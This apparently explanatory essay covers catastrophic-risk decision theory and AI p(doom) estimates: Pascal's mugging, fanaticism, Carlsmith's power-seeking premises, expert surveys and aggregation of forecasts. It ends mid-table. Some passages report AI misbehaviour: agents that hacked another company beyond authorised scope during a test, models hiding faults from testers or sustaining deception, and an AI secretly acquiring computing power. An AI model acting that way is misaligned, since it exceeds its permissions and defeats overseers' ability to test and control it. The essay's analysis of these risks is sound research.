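In *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, Millner (2013) reviewed these criticisms and found only the one about utility convincing. Several economists had objected that an infinite value for the first unit saved does not mean that people should save everything. Once some consumption is guaranteed to reach the future, consumption there cannot fall close to zero, so further units have a finite value. Millner replies that no climate policy guarantees this, because cutting emissions makes the worst outcomes less likely but does not rule them out.

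He then worked out when the sum is finite for a policy of that kind. Suppose that at high temperatures the probability density of warming falls in proportion to T^(−g), where *g* here describes the tail, and consumption falls in proportion to T^(−γ). The sum is finite only if

g > 1 + γ(η − 1)

If γ is 2, as in Nordhaus's own climate model, and η is also 2, the sum is finite only if *g* is above 3. A widely used theoretical distribution for climate sensitivity has a *g* of 2, so the sum is infinite. This undermines Nordhaus's suggestion that the theorem no longer applies directly once the analysis includes policies, though a firm upper limit on temperature would still make the sum finite.

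Limiting utility removes the infinity, but Millner thinks it raises an ethical question that economists had neglected, namely how bad a society should consider its own collapse. Asking individuals may not settle it. He shows that even if every person sets a finite limit on how bad a catastrophe could be, the combined valuation can still be unlimited, because a few extremely risk-averse people dominate it. For example, if half the population sets the limit at 3, a quarter at 9, an eighth at 27, and so on, the average limit grows in the same way as the sum in the toy example.

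Nordhaus and Weitzman ended up closer to agreement than the word "infinite" suggests. Nordhaus found no proof that the tail dominates climate policy, but he called the theorem a reminder to stay alert to the possibility. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the "simple basic ideas" behind his approach than to its technicalities. The best-supported of those ideas is that a climate policy analysis should state its assumptions about the worst outcomes and show how much its advice changes when those assumptions change.

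He suspected that the theorem might also apply to a few other dangers, including biotechnology and runaway computer systems. He was less worried about engineered crops, because evolution has already produced an enormous number of genetic combinations, most of which did not survive. He was also less worried about asteroids, because astronomers know a good deal about how often they strike.

### The mugger without a weapon

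Nordhaus's asteroid example shows that a nearly impossible outcome can control a decision made by formula. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky described a purer form of the problem in 2007 and named it Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness is reason enough to believe in God. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2009 version, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return tomorrow with twice its value. Pascal says this is very unlikely, so the mugger offers more. If Pascal thinks there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the mugger will keep his word, a promise of 2,000 times the wallet's value makes the bet favourable. As Pascal lowers the probability, the mugger raises the reward, until he promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days and Pascal hands over the wallet.

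If *p* is the probability that the mugger keeps his word, R the reward and W the value of the wallet, expected value says to pay whenever

p × R > W

The mugger chooses the reward R, so for any fixed probability *p* above zero, he can promise a finite reward large enough that paying has the higher expected value. Once Pascal has paid, he can expect the mugger to return.

Pascal could answer that bigger promises are less believable. If he thinks the chance of receiving R is never more than W/(100R), then *p* × R is at most a hundredth of the wallet's value, whatever the mugger promises. The economist Robin Hanson suggested that such a penalty on large promises is justified because very few people can be in a position to decide the fate of vast numbers of others. Yudkowsky objected that anyone who applies the penalty strictly would have to reject even overwhelming evidence of being in that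 position.

The same arithmetic appears in arguments about how to do good. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney, 2019) cites Bostrom's estimate that civilisations descended from ours might support the equivalent of 10⁵² human lives. If that estimate has only a 1% chance of being right, reducing the probability of extinction by one part in 10²⁰ is still worth 10³⁰ lives on average. A donor who maximises expected value would then choose that reduction over saving a billion people for certain. Philosophers use the term fanaticism for the implication that a tiny enough chance of a vast enough outcome outweighs any sure and modest good. The same holds for losses, so a tiny enough chance of a vast enough catastrophe would justify any finite sacrifice to avoid it.

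### Fifty thousand small steps

It is tempting to reject fanaticism outright, but the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that this has a price. Imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. Ten times the life for an extra 0.1% risk seems well worth it. He then offers the same terms again, and again:

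| Swaps made | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 0.005% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each swap multiplies the expected years of life by 9.99, yet after 50,000 swaps the person is practically certain to die that night. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every theory of such choices has to accept one of three unattractive positions:

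- Recklessness: every swap is an improvement, so the last ticket is better than the first. This is fanaticism.
- Timidity: at some point a swap stops being worthwhile, even though it offers an enormously greater reward for a tiny extra risk.
- Non-transitivity: each ticket is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first.

Few philosophers accept non-transitivity, because it makes people easy to exploit. Someone who prefers each ticket to the one before it, but prefers the first to the last, would pay a small fee for every swap and then pay again to get the first ticket back.

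### Accepting fanaticism

Hayden Wilkinson defended fanaticism in 2022, partly by arguing that people who reject it but still care about the total good in the world must let irrelevant facts affect their choices. Suppose they think extra happy lives matter less when there are already a great many. Whether they should accept a risky plan to save people today could then depend on how many happy lives there were in ancient Egypt, which the plan cannot change, so they might have to research ancient history before giving to charity.

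Wilkinson's argument makes fanaticism more respectable, but anyone who accepts it still has to deal with infinite rewards. Tarsney notes that under expected value, any chance of an infinite reward outweighs every finite consideration. Two options that each carry some chance of such a reward also come out equally good, the same problem that arose when Taleb and colleagues treated ruin as an infinite loss. If an option carries some chance of an infinite gain and some chance of an infinite loss, expected value cannot compare it with anything. A fanatic who takes all these chances seriously therefore gets little practical advice from expected value, including about whether to pay the mugger.

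### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Bradley Monton argued in 2019 that people should treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. The naturalist Buffon had already set such a limit in the eighteenth century at one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, which such men ignored. Under this rule, the mugger gets nothing, because no reward can compensate for a probability of zero.

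The limit is somewhat arbitrary, and the method also depends on how people describe the outcomes. Suppose the limit is one in a million and a laboratory has a one-in-500,000 chance of causing a pandemic. Someone who divides the pandemic into ten kinds, each with a chance of one in five million, could ignore every one of them. Petra Kosonen has examined versions of the method that avoid this problem. One ignores only the extreme ends of the distribution, adding up the chances of all outcomes at least as bad as a given one before applying the limit. All ten pandemics would then count, because their combined chance is above the limit.

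That repair does not help when the risks come from separate decisions. If 1,000 laboratories each have a one-in-two-million chance of causing a pandemic, each may ignore its own risk, but the chance of at least one pandemic is about one in 2,000. Kosonen has also shown that people who ignore small probabilities can accept a series of trades that is certain to leave them worse off. For catastrophic risks, the rule also brings back the division between "safe" and "unsafe".

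### Putting a ceiling on utility

A ceiling on utility stops the mugger in the same way as it stops Weitzman's sum. Suppose that saving N lives has a utility of

N ÷ (N + 1 billion)

which rises towards 1 but never reaches it. Saving one life is worth about one billionth, so a promise with less than a one-in-a-billion chance of coming true can never be worth a life, however many lives the mugger offers.

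The drawback is that the formula is too timid near the ceiling. Saving ten trillion lives has a utility of 0.9999. A 99.9% chance of saving 10³⁰ lives has a utility of only 0.999, so under the formula we should refuse an extra 0.1% risk even to save 100 quadrillion times as many people. The formula's figure of one billion is also a choice, and it determines which gambles are acceptable, much as the assumed value of civilisation determined whether to sacrifice 33% or 98% of consumption. But the choice is at least explicit, so anyone can change it and see what follows.

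### Requiring only stochastic dominance

Tarsney tries to keep expected value for ordinary decisions without having to obey the mugger. He starts from a much weaker rule that almost everyone would accept, which is that people should reject stochastically dominated options. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given payoff level and more likely to reach at least one. For example, an even chance of 10 or 4 dominates an even chance of 9 or 4.

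On its own, the rule is too weak. Between a sure gain of 1 and an even chance of 3 or nothing, neither option dominates, because the sure gain is more likely to yield at least 1 and the gamble is more likely to yield at least 3. Tarsney points out that one option can come to dominate for people who care about the total value in the world, because they are very unsure how much value there is apart from their own choice. Each option adds to this unknown amount, so they must compare the chances of reaching each possible total.

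Suppose the uncertainty about the background follows a two-sided exponential distribution, which peaks in the middle and falls away evenly on either side. The 50% chance of 3 dominates the sure gain of 1 once the background differs from its central estimate by more than about 2.1 on average. A one-in-a-million chance of 1.5 million has the same expected value, 1.5, but dominates the sure gain only when the average difference exceeds about 1.7 million. Someone with moderate background uncertainty must therefore take the first gamble but may decline the second. Tarsney thinks this fits the common intuition that taking a long shot at an astronomical reward is optional rather than irrational.

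His rule allows people either to refuse the mugger or to pay. It also makes what a person must do now depend on uncertainty about distant parts of the universe that the choice doesn't affect, which resembles the dependence on ancient Egypt that Wilkinson finds absurd. If that uncertainty is vast enough, the rule can even require people to take long shots. With an average difference of 10²¹ lives, a one-in-10²⁰ chance could outweigh saving one life for certain, if the reward were large enough.

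In one of two articles published in 2025, Tarsney develops the argument from background uncertainty into a defence of maximising expected value "to a point", stopping when tiny probabilities of extreme outcomes begin to decide the result. In the other, he argues against the view that people must always refuse fanatical gambles, because it conflicts with some very modest principles about choice, including that any outcome could be better or worse. He suggests that people who dislike fanaticism should settle for saying that such gambles are allowed but not required.

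### Big bang, low bar

Most warnings about technology are much less exotic than the mugger's promise, and people often dismiss them because the danger seems unlikely. Price (2023) proposes his title, *Big Bang, Low Bar*, as a slogan for a basic rule of safety: the greater the potential damage, the lower the probability at which people should take a risk seriously. The rule follows from the same comparison that set the threshold for banning mirror bacteria. If a safety check costs 1, the bar is a probability of one in 1,000 when the check would prevent a loss of 1,000, and one in a million when it would prevent a loss of a million.

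His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch on 28 January 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Cold weather had stiffened the O-rings, the elastic seals in its booster rockets. Six months before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied them, had warned of a catastrophe, and the night before it they argued for hours that it was too cold to fly. Thiokol's managers at first agreed and recommended a delay. NASA officials objected, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted to wait until April. The managers then overruled their engineers.

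NASA's management had aimed for a one-in-100,000 risk of losing a shuttle on any flight. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the Challenger inquiry, found that the agency's engineers put the risk at about one in 100. The shuttles flew 135 missions, and two ended in disaster. The chance of losing at least two would be 39% at the engineers' figure and less than one in a million at the managers' figure.

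Price applies the rule to artificial intelligence. In 2023 *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about an AI "doomsday" and concentrate on the harm AI was already doing. Price replies that people can worry about both, and that anyone who wants to set the danger aside needs to be extremely sure, because wrongly dismissing a danger to eight billion people would be far worse than wrongly investigating one. He suggests the record of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk.

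He recognises that the rule seems vulnerable to Pascal's mugging, because a big enough imagined disaster lowers the probability needed to justify precautions to almost nothing. He answers that any practical use of the rule has to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm, and that in the case of AI the probabilities they claim are "very far from tiny". Someone who thinks a catastrophe has a chance of several per cent does not need an astronomical number of future lives to justify precautions, just as nobody needed one to justify delaying *Challenger*.

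The reply cannot rest only on the size of the claimed probability, since a mugger could just as easily claim to be 90% certain to pay. It therefore depends mostly on expertise, which was easier to recognise in 1986. Thiokol's engineers had worked on the part they predicted would fail, whereas leading AI researchers, as Price acknowledges, disagree about a kind of system that nobody had yet built. Under Price's rule, their disagreement is a poor reason to dismiss the danger, but it leaves open how much weight to give any particular percentage.

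## Estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe

Researchers often express the danger from AI as p(doom), their informal estimate, as a percentage, of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The term became widely known in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), supported him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. The figures below come from two Axios articles, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* and *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

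| Who | Figure | Event | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Human extinction | Within ten years |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | 10–20% | Human extinction | Not stated |
| Elon Musk | Up to 20% | Not specified | Not stated |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | Not specified | Not stated |

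Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic, gives no percentage but thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of extinction within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He added that nobody knows how to estimate the probability.

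### Which doom, by when, and on what condition

Some people use "doom" to mean that every human dies, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of control over society. Someone who expected AI to kill 99% of humanity and spare the rest could truthfully put the chance of extinction near zero.

The period an estimate covers matters just as much. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance within ten years would mean about 1% a year and 54% by 2100, while a 10% chance by 2100 would mean only about 0.14% a year. Few people think the risk is constant, but two people who both say "10%" may still differ by a factor of seven on the risk for the coming year if they have different periods in mind.

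Many estimates also depend on an unstated condition. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, expects humanity to lose control permanently if it builds superintelligence without better alignment. This forecast leaves out how likely people are to build it that way. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, also quotes him as seeing an unquantified "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon.

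A low p(doom) can even come from taking the danger seriously. Suppose someone thinks that AI has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe without strict safeguards and a 1% chance with them, and is 90% sure that governments will impose them. The overall probability is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%

A government told only that the probability of an AI catastrophe is "about 6%" might decide that safeguards are unnecessary, even though the estimate is that low only because the forecaster expects safeguards.

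### Carlsmith's six premises

Breaking a probability estimate into steps can make it less vague. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) does this for one route to catastrophe, in which AI systems with flawed objectives take power from humans by 2070. Carlsmith reasoned that power is useful for almost any objective, so a capable system might seek it without anyone intending it to. Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

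| By 2070 | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can affordably build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands what power would gain it | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Making it safe from unintended power-seeking is much harder than making a dangerous version that still looks attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
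| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith had reasons to doubt each premise. On the fourth, he expected that smaller accidents would give warning and that market pressure and regulation would discourage mistakes on that scale. On the fifth, he pointed out that $1 trillion is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so far more would have to go wrong before humanity lost power altogether. He was least sure how to judge the third, because a system might hide its faults during testing, but testers would be looking for deception.

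Carlsmith called the result "highly-unstable" and in May 2022 raised it to more than 10%. Small changes can produce a revision of that size. For example, adding ten percentage points to the probability of each of the four middle premises doubles the total to 10%. When he tried low and high values throughout, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

Incidents in 2026 bear mainly on the third and fourth premises. L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that some 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked another company that summer to solve a problem. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, adds that this happened during a test, without the researchers running it knowing. Such breaches of authorised scope are evidence that dangerous behaviour can be hard to train out or notice. They are weaker evidence for the fourth premise, which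 requires deployed systems and vastly more damage, and have little bearing on the fifth. They may also be the kind of warning that Carlsmith hoped would lead people to act. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as quoted by Axios, judged that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control.

The mathematician Klainerman (2026) argues in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that nobody has shown that AI can keep improving itself without human help. He compares the problem with creating life in a laboratory, where chemists can make many components but cannot get them to sustain one another. This objection weakens forecasts of a runaway "intelligence explosion" more than it weakens Carlsmith's argument, which does not depend on one. Carlsmith's first premise requires only that AI outperform the best humans at tasks such as science, strategy or persuasion, and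 Klainerman expects machines to surpass people on more and more measures of intelligence.

### Long chains and long lists

Breaking a disaster into a long chain of steps can make it look less likely than it is. Someone who gives every step 80% because they are reluctant to go higher will get 51% with three steps, 26% with six and 7% with twelve, even if all three chains describe the same event. People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have happened, so they give the later ones probabilities that are too low.

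The statistician Nate Silver made a well-known error of this kind in 2015. He divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages and gave him a 50% chance at each, for a total of about 2%, but Trump won. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal suggests that Silver treated the stages as independent, when a candidate strong enough to survive one is more likely to survive the next. With a 50% chance at the first stage and 80% at each later one, the total would have been 16%.

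A chain of premises also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. Carlsmith describes his 5% as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking that does not fit all six premises. Even with that addition, his estimate excludes people misusing AI and a gradual loss of human influence in which no system seizes power.

Chains of probabilities can still be useful, because some events require many things to go wrong, and a single overall guess can hide that. Carlsmith checked his answer with a shorter chain of 65%, 35% and 20%, which also gives about 5%, but he admitted that this was a weak test because he had become too used to the longer version.

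Long lists of separate routes to catastrophe err in the opposite direction, by making the total probability too high. People who know little about a danger are often unwilling to call it less than 1% or 5% likely. titotal imagines a man who gives a 5% chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a giant eruption in the next 50 years, because a lower figure would seem overconfident. The scientific estimate is about one in 14,000. If he gave 5% to each of ten independent disasters, he would conclude that there was a 40% chance of at least one. Thinking of ten more would raise that to 64%.

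*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts, held over three rounds in late 2025. The experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had a more than 10% chance of a "catastrophic" outcome by 2030 if nothing changed. If those 18 were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. But the risks overlap, since a cyberattack might also be a case of dangerous capabilities or concentrated power. The survey also set a low threshold for catastrophe, at a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Hurricane Katrina cost about $160 billion. With practical safeguards in place, the experts put only five risks above 10%. These results are much more useful for deciding what to guard against than for estimating the chance of extinction.

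### What forecasters and researchers expect

In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, held a tournament lasting several months in which specialists and superforecasters estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 and tried to persuade one another. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call it the best exercise of its kind in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, although they draw a pessimistic lesson from it. Their essay gives these figures for extinction caused by AI:

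| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The organisers offered money for persuading others, but few people changed their minds. The institute then brought together 22 people from opposite sides of the debate. The initial median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 25% in the "concerned" group, who were all specialists, and 0.1% among the "sceptics", who were mostly superforecasters. They discussed their reasons and looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but neither group moved far towards the other. Narayanan and Kapoor note that much of the disagreement came from differences in worldview that went beyond AI.

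The way people are asked to answer can affect their estimates more than who they are. The institute asked 912 American college graduates for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and their median answer was 2%. It then asked people from the same sample to complete the phrase "1 in X", after showing them examples of rare events such as a one-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning. As titotal reports, the median fell to one in 30 million, 600,000 times lower, so at least one of the two answers must be very wrong. People may favour whole numbers when they answer in percentages, and seeing examples of rare events may lead them to give tiny probabilities.

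The largest surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group that has run them since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (September 2026) reports the latest, conducted in December 2024. According to Portfolio's Hungarian-language article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The median was 5% in the previous survey of 2,778 researchers, which AI Impacts published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

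AI Impacts sent the newer survey to 19,874 addresses and about 10% replied, so the results could be misleading if worried researchers were more likely to answer. The survey probably reached too few people at the leading companies, which now publish less in the journals and conferences where AI Impacts found respondents. Small differences in wording also had large effects. Respondents expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, but did not expect every occupation to be fully automated until 2098. AI Impacts could not fully explain the gap.

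The institute's more recent work shows how easily such results can be misread. It asked a panel of experts what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, and the average answer was 23%. Its report first presented this as a 23% probability of rapid progress, but an expert could be certain of rapid progress and still expect only 23% of the panel to agree. Comments on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* say the institute corrected the wording after criticism, to which titotal seems to have contributed.

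*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. The 10% figure matches the human median but adds little evidence, because the models learned from text in which people discuss p(doom), including earlier surveys. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a finding that bears more directly on policy. Over half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems, a view that doesn't require a precise p(doom).

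### Two ways to average 1% and 50%

Anyone who wants one number from many forecasters has to choose how to combine them, and the choice can matter as much as the forecasts. Suppose one person says 1% and another says 50%. The ordinary average is

(1% + 50%) ÷ 2 = 25.5%

The alternative is to average the odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A probability of 1% is odds of 1/99 and 50% is odds of 1. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product:

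√(1/99 × 1) ≈ 0.1005

Converting the odds back to a probability gives 0.1005 ÷ 1.1005, or about 9%. With the sceptics' 0.1% and the concerned group's 25%, the ordinary average is 12.6% and the geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of 1.8%.

The ordinary average makes sense for someone who thinks one of the two forecasters is right but doesn't know which. It stays high as long as either forecast is high. The geometric mean depends on ratios, so it is sensitive to the difference between 1% and 0.01%, which barely affects the ordinary average. It is also consistent under updating. If both forecasters learn something that multiplies their odds by ten, the geometric mean of their odds also rises tenfold, whereas averaging their new probabilities gives a different result from updating the old average.

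The weakness of using the geometric mean of the odds is that one extremely confident forecaster can dominate the result. Suppose one forecaster says 1% and another says 50%. If the first says one in a million instead, the combined estimate falls from 9% to 0.1%, while the ordinary average falls only from 25.5% to 25%. A forecaster who says zero brings the combined estimate to zero, whatever the others think. Neither method can correct an error that all the forecasters share.

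### The case against using the numbers in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people may forecast extinction as an academic exercise, but object to governments acting on the results. Their argument is partly about legitimacy. A government that restricts what people may do, for example by stopping companies from releasing AI models openly, owes those people an explanation they could reasonably accept. A forecaster's number is not an explanation, so they look for something that could justify the number.

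People usually estimate probabilities from past cases. An insurer uses the records of similar drivers, which statisticians call a reference class, to estimate the chance that a driver will crash. For AI, people have proposed reference classes such as the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass casualties. Narayanan and Kapoor think that none of these shows whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

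A reliable theory could make up for the lack of past cases. Astronomers can estimate the risk from giant asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate to large ones. The future of AI depends on inventions and political decisions, for which no comparable theory exists. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, and the reasons they gave in the 2022 tournament were mostly speculation that anyone might offer.

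Forecasters could still earn trust through a good record, as they have in politics, but a record is weak evidence of how well someone forecasts very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. That forecaster would give a one-in-a-million danger a probability of 1%, which is 10,000 times too high. Because this error affects only the rarest events and has almost no effect on the forecaster's score when they don't happen, detecting it would take around a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring rule and a trillion with another.

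They also suspect the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The usual scoring rule also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns a probability of zero to something that then happens. They think this encourages uncertain forecasters to choose the high end of their range.

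The last of these points is weaker than it looks. In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the rule rewards people for reporting the average of their range. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10%. The average is about 5%, which is far above the lower figure but is the right number for an expected-value calculation. As with the estimates of reactor meltdowns, the apparent exaggeration may just reflect uncertainty.

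Narayanan and Kapoor worry most about what governments would do with probability estimates. With eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of killing everyone means 80 million expected deaths, which could seem to justify almost any restriction. If the true chance is 0.01%, the figure is 800,000. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would be unwise to base world-changing decisions on estimates that could be wrong by a factor of 100. They would rather have forecasters predict nearer, more clearly defined events, such as effects on jobs, and have governments choose policies that help even if the risk of extinction is negligible.

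### Whether doubt favours either side

Defenders of forecasting reply that governments cannot avoid judging probability by refusing to use numbers, because calling a risk "negligible" is also an estimate, though a vaguer one. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is a forecast about the same unprecedented event. A commenter on the essay asked how they could be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk, and why policies should have to work if the risk is negligible but not if it is high.

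Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom. That is a reasonable political principle, much like Max More's presumption in favour of innovation, but it is not evidence that the danger is small. Someone who starts from the precautionary principle would place the burden on the companies instead. Doubt about the probability estimates therefore undermines a confident dismissal of the risk as much as a confident estimate of 50%.

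Defenders also argue that a forecast is useful because people can watch it change. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, less than two weeks before the invasion, while newspapers were still publishing confident predictions in both directions. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this example, since they don't dispute that forecasting works in geopolitics. The example supports p(doom) estimates only if people who are good at predicting wars are also good at predicting what AI will do.

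Forecasts of nearer milestones partly test how well each group predicts AI progress. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster expected this by 2028 and the public by 2037. It will soon be clear which group was closest. A group that keeps underestimating progress deserves less trust when it says that dangerous systems are far away, though predicting what AI can do is different from predicting whether people will keep control of it.

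How much the disagreement matters depends on the decision. In an invented example, a catastrophe would cost 10,000 units and a safety measure would reduce its probability by a tenth. If the measure costs 1 unit, it is worth adopting whenever the risk is above 0.1%. Both the superforecasters' median of 0.38% and the experts' 3% exceed that threshold, so the two groups can agree on the measure without settling their dispute. If the measure costs 10 units, the threshold rises to 1%, and only the experts' estimate exceeds it. An industry-wide halt would cost far more than an extra round of testing, so justifying it requires a better-supported probability.

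### When both theories fit the evidence

In most disputes, people who start with different opinions move closer together as evidence accumulates. A 2026 criticism is that this may not happen with unprecedented catastrophes, in which case a person's p(doom) would mainly reflect the framework they started with.

Suppose there are two theories of AI. On the dangerous one the chance of catastrophe is 40%, and on the benign one it is 1%. Alice gives the dangerous theory a weight of 80% and Bob gives it 20%. Their overall probabilities are

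Alice: 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 1% = 32.2%

Bob: 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 1% = 8.8%

Suppose another year passes without a catastrophe. If both theories predicted the year's events equally well, neither Alice nor Bob has any reason to change the weights, and they would still be 23 percentage points apart even after ten such years. With an asteroid, by contrast, each new observation of its path would favour some predictions over others until everyone agreed.

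The same event can even move their estimates further apart. For example, an AI system might discover thousands of security flaws in widely used software. Alice thinks this is three times more likely on the dangerous theory because the system could be used as a weapon. Bob thinks it is three times more likely on the benign theory because the system could be used to repair software. Alice's probability then rises to 37%, and Bob's falls to 4%.

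The catastrophe is also hard to define. Unless everyone is dead, nobody can confirm from any finite period of history that humanity has permanently lost its potential. Forecasters have to decide which setbacks count as final, and those with different frameworks will decide differently.

The argument is strongest when the rival theories make the same predictions, and critics doubt that they do. People who disagree about AI usually also disagree about algorithms, companies and governments, and everyday evidence bears on those subjects. For example, the behaviour of the agents at OpenAI is some evidence that training does not reliably produce obedient systems. But that evidence narrows the disagreement only if both sides agree on what it means.

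One remedy is for Alice and Bob to agree in advance on an observable warning sign and how strongly it should change their minds. Suppose they agree that an AI system secretly acquiring large amounts of computing power would be ten times more likely if the dangerous theory is true. If this happens, Alice's probability rises to 39% and Bob's to 29%, so the gap shrinks from 23 points to 10. If it does not happen by an agreed date, both should become less worried. The 22 participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's later study looked for signs of this kind. Another proposal is to replace the single probability with two separate judgments: how far the evidence supports a catastrophe and how far it leaves one possible.

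## The proposal to replace one probability with belief and plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (May 2026), Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposed that policymakers ask experts for more than a p(doom). He distinguishes randomness from ignorance. How a die lands is random, while not knowing what is written on its faces is ignorance. He thinks probability deals well with randomness but badly with ignorance, and that most of the uncertainty about AI is ignorance. Researchers can measure how often an AI model keeps up a deception in tests (85% of the time in one study he cites), but they don't know when a model would start deceiving people outside the tests or how society would respond.

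### Three answers about one die

Lohn imagines a six-sided die with three sides that nobody has seen. Of the three visible sides, one has a star and two are blank. He gives three reasonable answers to the question of how likely a star is:

- Belief in a star is 1/6, because only one side out of six definitely has one.
- The plausibility of a star is 4/6, because the three hidden sides might all have stars too.
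- A natural estimate of the probability is 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star and the hidden ones may be similar.

Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and plausibility is 100% minus the strength of the evidence against it. Suppose a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. Belief in his guilt is 80%, but the plausibility of his guilt is 100%, because the 20% chance that the witness is unreliable is not evidence that he is innocent.

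For AI, Lohn records an expert's opinion as a triplet [C, N, I], in which C is certainty that a catastrophe will happen, N is certainty that it won't, and I is ignorance. The three numbers add up to 1. Belief in a catastrophe is C and its plausibility is C + I. He converts a triplet into a probability with the formula

p = C ÷ (C + N)

The "concerned" group in the Forecasting Research Institute's study put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25%. Under Lohn's formula, that could mean [0.25, 0.75, 0] or [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. An expert who gives the first triplet claims to know everything relevant and thinks the evidence is three to one against a catastrophe. An expert who gives the second knows almost nothing, so a catastrophe is 99.7% plausible even though belief in it is 0.1%. A policymaker has little reason to pay for more research if the expert gives the first triplet, but a strong reason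 if the expert gives the second.

The formula treats the missing evidence as if it would divide in the same proportion as the known evidence. That is a mild assumption for a die with half its sides visible. It is a very strong one for the second expert, who has only 0.4% of the evidence. Lohn's footnote likens ignorance to a starting probability of 50%, which suggests dividing the ignorance equally between the two outcomes, but this gives different answers:

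| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Lohn's formula | Ignorance divided equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
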